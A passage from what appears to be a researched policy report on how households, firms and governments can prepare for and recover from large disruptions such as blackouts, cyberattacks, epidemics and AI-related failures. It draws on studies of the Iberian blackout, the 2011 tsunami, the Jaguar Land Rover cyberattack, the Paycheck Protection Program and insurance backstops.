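Only the grid operators could bring the power back. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so operators begin with a few that can start alone, often hydroelectric ones. They then connect nearby customers and other plants step by step, keeping supply and demand in balance. Spain and Portugal also drew power from France and Morocco, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*. France could help because automatic equipment had cut the peninsula off before the failure could spread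 across Europe, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

Spain's competition regulator later called the recovery "swift and effective". It also found that nobody had ever tested the whole restart process, and that some plants in the restart plan were unavailable on the day, so the operators had to use others (González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

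The blackout probably killed many more people than the official count suggests. Konstantinoudis and Riou used records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without it. In Spain, 167 more people than expected died on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Of these, 98 were women aged 85 or over. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths, though their range included zero.

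Over the full week, the excess in deaths in Spain was no longer clear. Some of the victims may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. The study has no data on causes of death, but it suggests that interruptions to home nursing, outpatient treatment and care in homes for the elderly may have contributed. If so, stored food would have saved few of these women.

In Portugal, Konstantinoudis and Riou detected no excess deaths. They suggest a shorter outage or more centralised elderly care as possible reasons, but cannot test either. The Portuguese authorities reacted fast. According to the timeline in *When the lights went out*, the civil protection agency contacted the grid operator within 14 minutes and learned within about half an hour that the outage could last up to a day. A family with a four-hour battery needs that information, but the Spanish authorities sent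 no mass text alert.

### Neighbours in a tsunami and a heatwave

Neighbours can arrive before an ambulance does. After the earthquake off north-eastern Japan on March 11, 2011, many coastal towns had half an hour or more before the tsunami reached them, too little time for emergency services to collect everyone who could not walk. Survivors described neighbours carrying elderly people to higher ground.

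Aldrich and Sawada (2015), in *The Physical and Social Determinants of Mortality in the 3.11 Tsunami*, examined why some towns lost nobody while others lost about 10% of their residents. They compared 133 municipalities by wave height, population, infrastructure, politics and social ties. Higher waves killed more people, but among otherwise similar towns, those with stronger social ties had lower death rates.

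The study's weak point is its measure of social ties. It had no count of friendships or visits for each town, so it used crime rates, assuming that people trust one another more where crime is low. Low-crime towns may differ in other ways that save lives, such as shorter walks to high ground or more residents who remember earlier tsunamis. Town averages also cannot show whether the people who died were the isolated ones.

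Social ties can also lead to deaths. About 254 members of Japan's volunteer fire brigades died or went missing in the disaster, some while closing sea gates or urging others to leave. Coastal communities there have a saying, *tsunami tendenko*, which means that each person should run without waiting for relatives, because so many people in earlier tsunamis died going back for someone. Towns can reduce the conflict between helping others and escaping by deciding beforehand who will fetch whom, and when helpers must stop and save themselves.

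*Heat-Related Deaths during the July 1995 Heat Wave in Chicago* (Semenza, Rubin and colleagues, 1996) compared 339 people who died with 339 people of similar age from the same neighbourhoods who survived. People who lived alone had 2.3 times the odds of dying, and people with a working air conditioner had about 70% lower odds. Living with others and having air conditioning both seem to have protected people, although those with air conditioning may also have been richer or healthier. Neighbours can still check on people during a blackout, when air conditioners stop working.

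### The first week: do emergency kits help?

Governments often advise households to store three days of supplies, because help may not reach everyone within the first 72 hours. Pickering, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *The Promotion of ‘Grab Bags’ as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy*, looked for evidence that emergency kits work and found very little. Of the 31 articles they reviewed, 22 simply treated owning a kit as a measure of preparedness. Heagele (2016), in *Lack of evidence supporting the effectiveness of disaster supply kits*, had reached a similar conclusion about American kits, but still favoured promoting them in case they help people hold out.

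Two surveys compared households with and without supplies after a hurricane, and neither found a benefit. In *Does Preparedness Matter?*, Clay, Goetschius and colleagues (2020) interviewed 1,114 New York households roughly two to three years after Hurricane Sandy. People with an evacuation plan had 2.4 times the odds of saying they had not recovered, and those with a supply of prescription medicine had 2.3 times the odds of having used medical services.

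People who are ill or live where it floods have more reason to prepare, so this doesn't mean that plans and medicine did harm. Some of the outcomes were also a poor test of preparation, since emergency supplies don't keep water out of a basement.

Rumph, Kieszak and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency supply kits and medical self-sufficiency*, asked a more suitable question. They surveyed 1,342 households in Florida after Hurricane Ian to see whether those with a kit were less likely to leave home for medicine. Households with a kit instead had 27% higher estimated odds of leaving, with a range from 19% lower to about twice as high. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely unless the kit owners were sicker in ways the survey missed. The researchers did not know what medicine the kits contained, if any.

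Neither survey measured whether people went hungry or thirsty, or whether they queued for water that someone else needed more, which are the problems a kit is meant to prevent. A randomised trial of free kits in a hurricane-prone county could test whether kits prevent them.

In *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness*, Amberson, Heagele and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 studies of programmes meant to persuade households to prepare, with 6,149 participants in total. The programmes included classes, counselling and phone calls, and the comparison groups got nothing or ordinary public information.

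The review could combine only two trials, with 403 people, on the supplies people held, and it found no demonstrated effect. One trial showed a large gain and the other none, so the combined range is very wide. If 180 of every 1,000 households would have supplies without a programme, between 28 and 984 could have them with one.

Across six trials with 1,343 people, the review found a small effect, about half a standard deviation, on behaviour such as making an emergency plan. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant did better than about 70% of the comparison group. Amberson and colleagues rate the certainty of this result very low. Participants usually reported their own behaviour and often knew which group they were in. Six of the 17 studies dealt with violence by partners, where being prepared means things like hiding money and spare keys. These studies are weak evidence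 of who will store water for a blackout.

*Non-material preparedness in household disaster readiness* (Mi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of training and education. Most reported gains in knowledge, skills or preparedness, but none measured whether people survived a disaster or came through it in better health. In one of these, an American and Turkish study, researchers visited homes to check whether people had secured their furniture against earthquakes. After three months, households that had attended workshops and those that had not showed similar improvements. The visits alone may have prompted people to act.

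Giving people supplies is simpler than persuading them to buy some. In *Nurses Taking on Readiness Measures (N-TORM)*, 31 elderly or medically frail people each worked through a booklet with a nurse and received a free kit. Their average preparedness score rose from 5.5 to 20.2. The study had no comparison group, and some of the rise may reflect the kit itself. But free supplies, such as a battery or water container, reach people who could not have afforded them.

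### The case for cheap preparation

The evidence for emergency kits is poor, but a cheap kit can be worth having even if it saves few lives. Ben_Norman (2026) recommends spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that private preparation is useless if AI kills everyone and unnecessary if life goes on as normal, so it matters in the "messy middle", such as a severe pandemic or an attack on infrastructure. He suggests food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks, a reusable respirator and better security for online accounts.

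A rough calculation suggests how much preparation for outages is worthwhile. Suppose the supplies cost £300, the week of effort is worth £600, and both last ten years, which comes to £90 a year. If the yearly chance of a serious week-long outage is 1%, the preparation has to be worth £9,000 to the household in that week to break even. A smaller effort, with £100 of supplies and two hours worth £30, comes to £13 a year, so it needs to be worth only £1,300. Stored water, a torch and tins the family would eat anyway are easily worth that much. Ben_Norman's full week is harder to justify on outages alone, though it also covers fraud and epidemics.

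*Personal AI Planning* starts from nearly the opposite view, that very capable AI will probably turn out either very well or very badly, and that personal choices matter most if AI proves no more important than the internet. The disagreement makes little difference to the case for basic supplies, which are just as useful in a winter storm. It matters more for expensive preparation that would help only in an AI disaster.

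People also need to match supplies to their own circumstances. In *‘More stressful than cancer’*, a study of cancer patients in Puerto Rico during Hurricane Maria in 2017, most participants had only canned food and water, and very few had a generator or a water tank. Some were in the middle of cancer treatment, which an ordinary emergency kit cannot replace.

### When a cyberattack stops one service

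A cyberattack may disable a single service without cutting off electricity. In December 2023, hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. Many of them bought SIM cards from rival companies, and these worked because the attackers had hit only one operator. A second SIM on another network is cheap, but it would not help if both networks relied on the same failed electricity supply or software.

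Hospitals are harder to replace. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals, in which criminals lock computers and demand payment. The number of patients treated fell by about a fifth in the first week. For Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, the paper estimated that the chance of dying there rose from about 3% to 4%. Patients might reduce the danger by carrying a printed list of their medicines, but they cannot replace the hospital's laboratory.

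Households can do more to protect themselves against fraud. Ben_Norman recommends unique passwords, two-factor authentication, an offline copy of important files and a family rule that nobody sends money in response to an urgent message without first checking through another channel. This rule costs nothing and may prevent the largest loss, because AI makes it easier to imitate a relative's voice.

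### Epidemics

In an epidemic, a two-week stock of food lets a household stay home while officials work out how the disease spreads, but it runs out before a vaccine arrives. A reusable respirator lasts longer than the food, and Ben_Norman says one with filters costs roughly £20 to £40. He warns that it must fit the wearer's face, that beards interfere with the fit and that family members will probably need different sizes.

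Evidence suggests that ordinary masks help, but only modestly when many people don't wear them. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Community Masking on COVID-19*, ran a randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Free masks and encouragement raised correct mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. A respirator that seals against the face filters much better than the masks in that trial, so it should protect its wearer better, but it is unknown how many households would wear one correctly for months.

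People also need to be able to stay home. *COVID-19 Emergency Sick Leave Has Helped Flatten the Curve in the United States* (Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth, 2020) compared states where a federal law gave workers new access to sick pay with states where workers already had it. The new sick pay was associated with about 400 fewer confirmed cases per state per day. Workers without sick pay can use savings to stay home, but colleagues are still exposed to anyone who has neither.

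Trust between strangers may matter as much as formal planning. *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) studied 177 countries and found that official pandemic-readiness scores did not predict infection rates. Countries where people trusted one another had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections. Causation is far from certain, however, because countries with high trust also tend to have less corruption and better public services.

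Neighbours have to help differently in an epidemic, because gathering everyone in a heated hall could spread the disease. They can still help by leaving shopping on doorsteps. But only large public and commercial efforts can produce a vaccine. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, while Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) put the figure at about 2.5 million through 2024. Even the lower estimate is far more deaths than household supplies could plausibly prevent.

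### Recovery: who pays, and who gets left out

After the emergency, money becomes useful again as shops reopen and builders and doctors return to work. Sawada and Shimizutani (2008), in *How Do People Cope with Natural Disasters?*, studied households after the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan. Families used savings to replace smaller possessions and borrowed to deal with damage to their homes. Those who had been unable to borrow before the earthquake could not keep up their spending. An emergency fund therefore helps with recovery as well as job loss, but few families save enough to rebuild a house.

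Hurricane Katrina, a far larger disaster, destroyed more than 200,000 homes in 2005, yet American tax records show that its victims' incomes recovered surprisingly well. In *The Economic Impact of Hurricane Katrina on Its Victims*, Deryugina, Kawano and Levitt (2018) compared people who had lived in New Orleans with residents of similar cities that the storm missed. The victims' incomes fell at first but overtook the comparison group's within a few years. Many of the victims never moved back to New Orleans.

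Tax returns do not record losses other than income, such as flooded houses, friends who moved to other states and relatives who died. The study also measures the combined result of moving, insurance, public aid and the building boom in New Orleans, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But it is strong evidence that people can earn a living again after losing almost everything, provided the rest of the country is still functioning.

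After hurricanes, ordinary welfare programmes paid for more of the recovery than disaster aid did. In *The Fiscal Cost of Hurricanes* (2017), Deryugina estimated that in the decade after a hurricane, programmes such as unemployment insurance and public health cover paid an extra $780 to $1,150 per resident of the affected counties, compared with about $160 in direct disaster aid. A government judging its readiness for an AI-caused disaster should therefore check its benefit system as well as its emergency fund.

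Moving away also seems to have saved lives. In *Does When You Die Depend on Where You Live?*, Deryugina and Molitor (2020) followed elderly and disabled people from New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina killed some of them immediately, but it raised the group's eight-year survival rate by about 2 percentage points, mostly because many moved to healthier places.

Private insurance pays for losses that public aid covers only in part. Gallagher and Hartley (2017), in *Household Finance after a Natural Disaster*, found that the worst-flooded residents of New Orleans ended up with less debt because homeowners used flood insurance payouts to pay off their mortgages. This protected their finances but did not rebuild their neighborhoods, so a town that needs its residents back cannot assume that well-insured owners will return.

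Insurance gives countries a similar advantage. *Unmitigated Disasters?* (von Peter, von Dahlen and Saxena, 2012), a Bank for International Settlements paper, studied natural catastrophes worldwide from 1960 to 2011. A typical major catastrophe cut economic growth by 0.6 to 1 percentage points at first, and the total loss of output grew to two or three times that. Almost all the lasting damage came from uninsured losses. When insurance covered enough of the loss, the economy recovered without a measurable long-term loss of output.

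This may partly reflect other strengths of well-insured countries, such as sound banks and governments that can borrow cheaply, although the researchers allowed for differences in income. The finding still makes sense, because an insured factory owner can order new machines straight away, while an uninsured one has to find a lender first.

Local groups can speed up recovery for their members and slow it for everyone else. Aldrich (2011), in *The Externalities of Strong Social Capital*, studied villages in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu after the 2004 tsunami. Hamlet and parish councils helped their members organise and put them in touch with aid agencies, but made recovery harder for people outside the councils, including women, migrants, Muslims and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system. An aid agency that takes its list of victims from a well-organised council can miss the people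 who need help most, so it should also let them apply directly.

### If the outage is wider, longer or repeated

Much of the encouraging evidence on recovery comes from disasters in which unharmed places could help. Spain and Portugal restarted their grids with power from France and Morocco, and people from New Orleans found homes and jobs in undamaged cities. If AI agents attacked the grids of many countries at once, that help could disappear. The findings on insurance might not hold either, because they come from disasters that left most of the world's insurers and their customers unharmed.

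Local help carries over better. A neighbour can check on an old man living alone without electricity, and stored water is useful however far the outage extends. But neither helps for long. Kishore and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 households and found that they had been without electricity for an average of 84 days by the end of the year. Two weeks of supplies would have covered a sixth of that time. People attributed about a third of the deaths after the hurricane to delayed or interrupted medical care, so in a long outage the priority has to be clinics, medicine and fuel for the clinics' generators.

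Attackers can also time a blackout for more dangerous weather than the mild April day of Spain's outage. Stone and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, simulated a blackout during a heatwave in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix and found that it would more than double heat deaths. The 167 excess deaths in Spain are therefore a poor guide to the toll of a deliberate attack.

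Repeated outages call for different supplies. If the power fails for eight hours every day, a battery that recharges in between is more useful than a large store of food. Ukraine has had repeated outages since Russia began bombing its grid in October 2022. Households bought power banks and generators, and the government opened thousands of public shelters with heating, electricity and internet access. The shelters serve people who can't afford their own equipment and people whose equipment fails.

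Restarting the grid is also harder if the attackers are still inside its computers. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by opening switches remotely. They flooded the call centre with calls so customers could not report the failure. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. Grid operators elsewhere can do the same only if they keep enough trained staff and manual controls. Spain's restart went well despite several plants in the plan being out of service, but its operators did not have to worry about someone switching the grid off again.

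## Keeping firms running: reserves, insurance and public support

A firm can restore its computers within days of an attack and still go bankrupt a month later, because it still owes wages, rent and loan repayments while it has little or nothing to sell. A firm whose own computers never failed can also go bankrupt if its biggest customer stops buying.

Suppose a parts maker has fixed costs of £40,000 a week. Its only customer halts production for five weeks, then takes twelve weeks to return steadily to normal orders. The parts maker loses all its sales during the halt and on average half of them during the recovery, so it has to find £200,000 and then another £240,000, which together equal eleven weeks of fixed costs. If it had planned only for the halt, it would run out of money just as orders began to return.

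### Cash and low debt

*How Valuable is Financial Flexibility when Revenue Stops?* (Fahlenbrach, Rageth and Stulz, 2020) tests whether strong finances protected American listed companies when COVID-19 cut their revenue. It counts a company as financially flexible if it had more cash, less debt due within a year and less long-term debt. Between February 3 and March 23, 2020, the shares of highly flexible companies fell by 9.7 percentage points less than those of inflexible ones in the same industry. That made their fall 26% smaller, which implies losses of roughly 28% for the flexible companies and 37% for the inflexible ones.

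On March 24, when investors learned that Congress would probably pass a rescue package, the flexible companies' shares rose less, presumably because they needed rescue less. As the market recovered, the most flexible companies stayed ahead of similar firms, with a lead of 8.3 points at the end of May.

Low long-term debt protected share prices more consistently than cash did, so a firm can prepare by paying off a loan as well as by saving. In the version of their paper published in 2021, Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that cash helped most at the companies most exposed to the pandemic. If the average company had kept three years of dividends and share buybacks, its share price would have fallen only 2 points less, although many commentators blamed companies for giving shareholders too much money before the crisis.

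This is a fairly good test, because companies didn't arrange their 2019 finances with a pandemic in mind. But companies with little debt may also be better managed, and share prices reflect what investors expected, not which firms survived. A listed company can also sell new shares when it needs money, but the parts maker can't.

Reserves also have a cost. If the parts maker could earn 6% a year more by putting its £440,000 into new machines, keeping the money idle costs it £26,400 a year. With a 2% yearly chance of such a stoppage, its expected loss is £8,800 a year, so insurance at twice that price would still be cheaper than holding the full reserve. The firm would do best to hold enough cash for the first few weeks and insure the rest, provided the insurer pays before the cash runs out.

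### Insurance that pays late

Business interruption insurance replaces lost profit and covers continuing costs while a firm cannot trade normally. *Insurance as a Double-Edged Sword* (Poontirakul, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined how well it worked in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the February 2011 earthquake. In the first three to six months, damaged firms with this insurance were more likely to survive than uninsured ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Two to three years later, the insured firms had clearly improved their productivity and performance, though they may also have been better run to begin with.

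Some firms had received less than 80% of their claim after two and a half years. In an earlier version of the study, *The role of commercial insurance in post-disaster recovery* (2016), these firms did worse than damaged firms with no insurance. That could happen if owners put off borrowing or reopening while they waited for a payout. But the evidence that they did worse is weak. The published version, *Insurance as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports only that there was no statistically significant evidence that these firms did better than uninsured ones. Even so, late payment may have cancelled the benefit of being insured.

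The NZ Herald describes two other problems. Policies typically paid out for 12 months, which might be enough after a fire in one factory but was too short when thousands of damaged buildings needed engineers and building permits. Some owners also got nothing because their own building was undamaged.

The parts maker would have a similar problem with an ordinary policy, since its own machines and computers still work. It needs cover that applies when a named customer stops buying and lasts until that customer's orders recover. It should also ask for an early part-payment, because a correct settlement two years later would come too late to cover this month's wages.

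### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025, hackers broke into the computers of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by India's Tata Motors. JLR shut down its systems, and its British factories stopped making cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit body that rates the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The attack appears to be the most expensive cyberattack the country has suffered.

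JLR seems to have had no insurance against the cyberattack. The trade publication The Insurer reported soon afterwards that the company had not finalised a cyber policy before the attack. JLR was large enough to absorb the losses, although it reported £196 million in direct costs from the attack for the quarter to September, on top of its lost sales.

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) bore more than half of the national loss, and most of the rest fell on its suppliers, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. JLR buys directly from nearly a thousand firms, which in turn buy from thousands more, and none of them could have made JLR's network more secure. The Cyber Monitoring Centre found that some suppliers cut pay or laid people off, and at least one took out a loan with a personal guarantee. Others had less than a week's cash left, according to Business Today's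 *UK Aids Jaguar Land Rover With £1.5 Billion Guarantee* (2025), which cites Reuters.

In late September, the British government agreed to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. A commercial bank would lend the money, JLR would have five years to repay it, and the government's export credit agency would cover losses if JLR failed to do so. Computing's *Government issues £1.5bn loan guarantee to JLR after cyberattack halts production* calls this the first known case of the government giving a company financial help because of a cyberattack.

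The guarantee was mainly meant to help suppliers, as DW points out, because some depended on JLR for almost all their cash. But the loan went to JLR, so suppliers gained only if JLR passed the money on. JLR paid off outstanding bills, and in October it offered some suppliers payment in advance. A firm three steps down the supply chain still had to wait for every company in between to pay.

Guarantees are cheap if the borrower is basically sound. If there were a 2% chance that JLR would default and the government would lose the full £1.5 billion, the expected cost would be £30 million, which is small compared with the damage. The same guarantee for a company whose product AI had made worthless would probably cause a large loss.

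JLR began restarting production in October and said it was back to normal levels by mid-November. The Cyber Monitoring Centre had assumed the recovery would take until early January, so its estimate may be too high. In its model, each week without production cost JLR £108 million, or £540 million for five weeks. A steady recovery from October 8 to early January adds about £670 million, because output averages half its normal level. A recovery completed by mid-November adds about £300 million.

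A year after the cyberattack, JLR's chief operating officer said the company had recovered very well, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Un an après la cyberattaque* (2026). The executive was speaking on the day JLR opened orders for a new electric car, and small suppliers may have fared worse.

It also took a long time to learn who was responsible. A loose group of cybercriminals first claimed the attack, but by June 2026 investigators saw Russian involvement, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). Such delays can hold up insurance payments after a very large attack, because insurers may want to know who the attackers were before they pay. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, requires its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

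### Why firms spend too little on protection

Suppose an upgrade costing £15 million a year would cut the yearly chance of another such attack on JLR by one percentage point, saving the country an expected £19 million a year. If JLR bears 55% of the loss, it would save only about £10.5 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to buy the upgrade.

The gap between what protection is worth to a firm and what it is worth to everyone is wider for a small software company whose failure could stop hundreds of customers from operating. If the company bears £1 million of a £100 million loss, it has reason to spend only a hundredth of what its protection is worth to everyone. Bankruptcy weakens its incentive further, because a company with £2 million in assets can't lose more than that, however much damage it does.

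Firms may also hold back from investing in security because their partners are insecure. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, expects AI to revive this "weakest-link" problem, which scholars described after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. For example, a £30,000 upgrade might remove a 4% chance of an attack that would cost a firm £1 million. If the firm's partners are secure, the upgrade saves it £40,000 on average. If there is also a 50% chance that an attack on a partner will cause the same loss anyway, the upgrade saves only £20,000. Each firm will therefore invest only if the others do.

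Large companies can solve part of this problem by writing security standards into their suppliers' contracts. But a parts maker that depends on JLR is in no position to inspect JLR's network, so regulators have to set the standard for companies on which many others depend.

### Emergency loans for almost everyone

A guarantee for one company is not enough when a shock hits most firms. In 2020, the US Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent small businesses about $800 billion. A firm could borrow up to ten weeks of payroll costs, and the government would forgive the loan if the firm spent at least 60% of it on pay and largely maintained its staffing and wages. Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, used payroll records and earlier research to trace where the money went.

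The programme was very fast. Congress let ordinary banks process the loans, and most of the 2020 money went out in April and May. In the end, 94% of eligible employers took part. Loans that arrived even slightly earlier saved more jobs, while those made in 2021 had no visible effect on employment. Banks tended to serve existing customers first, so larger firms generally got their money sooner than small ones.

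The programme was also very expensive, preserving 2 to 3 million job-years (one job kept for one year) at a cost of $169,000 to $258,000 each. Autor and colleagues calculate that only 23% to 34% of the money, or about $58,000 per job-year, went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders, including those of the firms' creditors and suppliers. About three quarters of all the money ended up with the richest fifth of households, whereas expanded unemployment benefits were spread far more evenly.

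The programme was meant not only to save jobs but also to keep firms in business by helping them pay rent and bills, so cost per job is a somewhat unfair measure. The loans reduced temporary closures among small firms, but it is less clear that they prevented permanent ones.

Autor and colleagues blame the waste on missing administrative systems. The United States had no quick way to tell which firms were in trouble, so Congress had to choose between helping nearly all of them and helping the right ones late. Other rich countries had better records and targeted their aid more accurately. A government could prepare by collecting monthly sales and payroll figures through the tax system. It could then lend to every affected firm immediately and later require full repayment from those whose sales had held up.

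### Paying firms to cut hours instead of jobs

Under short-time work, an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of laying people off, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Giupponi and Landais (2019), in *Subsidising labour hoarding in recessions*, studied Italy's scheme during the Great Recession by comparing eligible firms with similar ineligible ones. In firms that used the scheme, hours per worker fell by 40% and the number of employees was 40% higher than it would otherwise have been.

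Italian firms could claim the subsidy for up to a year, and its effect on employment disappeared soon after the subsidy ended. Two years after joining the scheme, workers were no more likely to have a job than similar workers who had been laid off, and their total income was no higher.

Critics say that such subsidies preserve jobs that will disappear anyway, and the Italian evidence partly supports them. The firms that were least productive before the recession were three times as likely as more productive ones to use the scheme. By holding on to workers, they also slowed hiring at healthier firms nearby. But jobs were so scarce that workers had few better jobs to move to, and Giupponi and Landais estimate that Italy was better off with the scheme. Without it, productivity would have been about 2% higher, but unemployment would have been almost 2% higher too, and overall welfare about 2%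 lower.

The critics' argument is much stronger if AI has replaced the work for good. Suppose an employer has nothing for a worker on $50,000 to do for six months. Replacing half the worker's pay costs the public $12,500, whether through a short-time subsidy or unemployment benefit. The subsidy also keeps the worker attached to the firm. If orders return, the employer needn't recruit and train someone new, and the worker avoids the lasting loss of earnings that often follows a layoff. If the work never returns, that attachment is worthless, and the worker has lost six months they could have spent finding another job. In their published study, Giupponi and Landais likewise find that the scheme significantly hinders workers' movement between firms when a shock is persistent.

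Employers often won't know at first whether the work will come back. Some will replace staff with AI and find that it makes too many mistakes, so a few months' subsidy could prevent layoffs they would regret. An article from Bocconi University proposes making employers pay part of the cost, as one way to find out what they expect. If replacing a worker costs $10,000 and the firm must contribute $2,500 to keep one, it will take part only if it sees at least a 25% chance of needing that worker again. A firm with no cash could pay its share later.

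Short-time work suits a cyberattack better, because customers still want the product. JLR's suppliers improvised something similar by letting workers bank hours, taking time off now and working it back later. The workers' union, Unite, called for a wage subsidy during the shutdown. The subsidy would have reached workers in small firms more directly than a loan to JLR.

### What insurers will cover when AI is involved

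Insurers have begun to limit what they will pay for damage caused by AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which pay when a firm harms someone else. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

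A firm may be insured against hackers who use AI but not against mistakes by its own AI agent. Older policies that don't mention AI may cover such mistakes by default, but a firm could lose that cover at the next renewal without noticing.

Insurers mainly fear correlated claims. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but could not handle one error that caused 10,000 losses.

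Other insurers now cover AI failures. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. If a chatbot that used to answer 95% of questions correctly drops to 85%, for example, the policy can pay for the resulting damage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, checks AI agents against a safety standard before insuring them. These products could give firms a reason to test their AI properly. They are designed for failures that affect one customer at a time, and a failure that affected thousands at once could exhaust the money available for claims.

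A government backstop could cover those larger losses, and terrorism insurance offers a precedent. Jackson argues that AI involves uncertainty similar to that after September 11, 2001, when many people feared private insurers would drop terrorism cover because nobody could predict the next attack. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer the cover and commits the government to sharing very large losses. Each insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums on the relevant policies. The government then pays 80% of the rest if losses across the industry exceed $200 million, up to a total of $100 billion a year.

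If AI losses were covered the same way, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government would pay the other $800 million, so the insurer could survive a loss that might otherwise have ruined it.

Copying the terrorism law exactly would be a mistake, though. Under that law, a government minister certifies that an event was terrorism, but it could take months to establish whether an AI agent, a hacker or an ordinary software fault caused an outage. Firms also have far more control over this risk than over terrorism, because they decide how much access to give their AI agents, and a free backstop would make them less careful.

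Britain's terrorism scheme, Pool Re, is a better model because it charges insurers for protection. The American nuclear insurance scheme is another. Each plant must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the plant operators have to contribute. Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI and insurance, has proposed applying lessons from the nuclear scheme to AI developers. A similar scheme would give developers a reason to watch one another's safety, but its fund would be weakest if the same accident also bankrupted the companies that had to pay.

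### Can resilience give a firm an edge?

Jackson argues that firms and countries should see resilience as a way to beat their rivals. AI will bring ongoing benefits, and ongoing costs from accidents, misuse and disruption. The first to obtain advanced AI benefits sooner, but a slower rival that handles the costs better may overtake it. In his illustration, a rival whose costs are 5% lower eventually pulls ahead.

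The figure of 5% is hypothetical, and the conclusion depends heavily on how large the costs are. Let AI bring each firm benefits of $100 million a year. The leader has yearly costs of C, the rival has costs of 0.95C, and the rival starts T years later. Their total gains are equal after:

*T × (100 − 0.95C) / 0.05C years*

The table shows the result for a head start of five years.

| Leader's yearly costs | Rival's yearly saving | Time until the rival catches up |
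|---|---|---|
| $95 million | $4.75 million | About 10 years |
| $80 million | $4 million | 30 years |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | 105 years |
| $10 million | $0.5 million | 905 years |

A resilient firm can overtake the leader within a manager's career only if AI does nearly as much harm as good. If the harm is greater than the benefit, the leader loses money every year, and a firm that had never adopted AI would do better still, unless other firms' accidents spread to it. The table also leaves out the cost of resilience measures. In the first row, measures costing more than $4.75 million a year would wipe out the advantage.

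The evidence from 2020 gives Jackson's argument some support. Investors favoured companies with strong finances when revenue stopped, and those companies kept their advantage during the recovery. But Fahlenbrach and colleagues did not measure what the companies had given up in earlier years by holding spare cash and borrowing less.

Many of the steps Jackson recommends would pay for themselves even without a race. A firm can limit how many orders an AI agent may place per hour, so that an error doesn't turn one order into thousands. It can also restrict the agent's access to other systems, keep a way to switch it off and practise working without it. Most of the savings go to the firm that takes these steps. A firm has much less competitive reason to pay for protection that mainly helps its suppliers and customers, especially if a rival can undercut it by not buying that protection.

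## How private preparation changes the collective effort

A family that buys a generator also affects people who don't have one. In a blackout, rescuers can go to someone else first. But the family may lose interest in paying for a more reliable grid, and if enough families do, the grid gets worse for everyone who can't afford a generator.

### One dam for the village, or one for each house

*Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment that tested whether private protection weakens cooperation. It gives the example of a coastal village facing rising seas. The villagers can build a dam around the whole village, which protects even those who paid nothing towards it. Anyone with enough money can instead build a dam around their own house.

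The experiment had 200 players in 50 groups of four. In each round a group had 360 units, an average of 90 per member. All four members decided at the same time how much to put towards a public solution, how much towards a private one and how much to keep. The public solution cost 180 units and protected the whole group. A private solution protected only its buyer and cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 units, depending on the stage of the game, and in one stage it was unavailable. A member who ended a round without either protection lost everything they had kept.

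In half the groups every member had 90 units. In the other half, two members had 120 and two had 60.

When private protection was unavailable, 78% of groups built the public solution, and unequal groups did about as well as equal ones. Groups cooperated less often as private protection became cheaper. At a price of 45, none of the equal groups built the public solution, and 93% of their members protected themselves privately. Among the unequal groups, 26% built the public solution, and only 55% of members protected themselves privately.

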